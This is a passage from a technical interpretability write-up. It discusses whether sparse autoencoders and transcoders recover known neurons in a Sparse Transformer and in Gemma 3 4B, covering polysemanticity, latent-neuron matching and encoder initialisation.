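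This answer is only partly convincing, because every version has the same basic form as the MLP and they differ only in the rule for how many results to keep. The width was also always set to the true value. A stronger check would use an MLP that computes its neurons differently, such as a gated one, and dictionaries that are too narrow or too wide.

The other explanation is that the SAE's one-layer encoder can't identify which eight neurons produced an output. Crowding alone wouldn't make this hard. If the neurons' output directions were random and their strengths equal, interference would be only about 0.17, and an inactive neuron would almost never read as high as an active one. But trained directions aren't random and strengths vary, so the task may still be hard. Fixing the SAE's decoder at the true directions and training only the encoder would test this. If the error stays high, the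 encoder is the problem, but if it falls, the SAE can represent the right solution and the original training didn't find it.

### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the Sparse Transformer to observe how polysemantic neurons form. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle layer's 8,192 sparse neurons, and it reached an error of 0.078. They then measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active.

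About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including predicting parts of the body after "own" and verbs after "they". The mixing also appeared in the dense neurons' weights, where a weighted average of the sparse neurons' weight vectors had a cosine of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's vector, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

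The figure of 150 may overstate the mixing. Eight sparse neurons are active on every token, so if one of them drives a dense neuron, the other seven will also appear partly responsible. The experiment also has a dense layer imitate a sparse one, and nobody knows whether ordinary training does anything similar. But it does provide a polysemantic layer whose original sparse neurons are known. Training an SAE and a transcoder on that layer and checking which of them recovers those neurons would be a much fairer test than one on neurons that are already sparse.

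### Does the result carry over?

Transcoders also find neurons in ordinary models. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of increasing width on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has gated MLPs. With 32,000 latents, 78% of the neurons had at least one closely matching latent, and the share rose to 93% with 256,000 latents. So this part of the Sparse Transformer result doesn't require the MLP to be built like a transcoder.

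The latents that matched a neuron were also the most repeatable. Of the 9,800 latents that recurred in a second run of the narrowest transcoder, 7,600 matched a neuron. In the widest, which has a million latents, 22,000 recurred and 10,500 of those matched a neuron, so wide transcoders find some repeatable units that aren't copies of neurons. The latents that didn't match a neuron added little to one measure of faithfulness, how similarly the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that matched a neuron scored the same on their own, and the rest scored about 0.05.

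Recovery also depends on how the encoder is initialised. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised it with the neurons' own input directions, the share of latents aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. The loss therefore can't be used to choose between the two sets of latents, and the Sparse Transformer's scores might change a good deal with a different initialisation.

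Scoring units only by how well they match neurons also misses what a transcoder can add. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did. Such latents would fail a test based only on matches to neurons. They may in fact be failures, since nobody has shown that the model itself uses a separate unit for each phrase.
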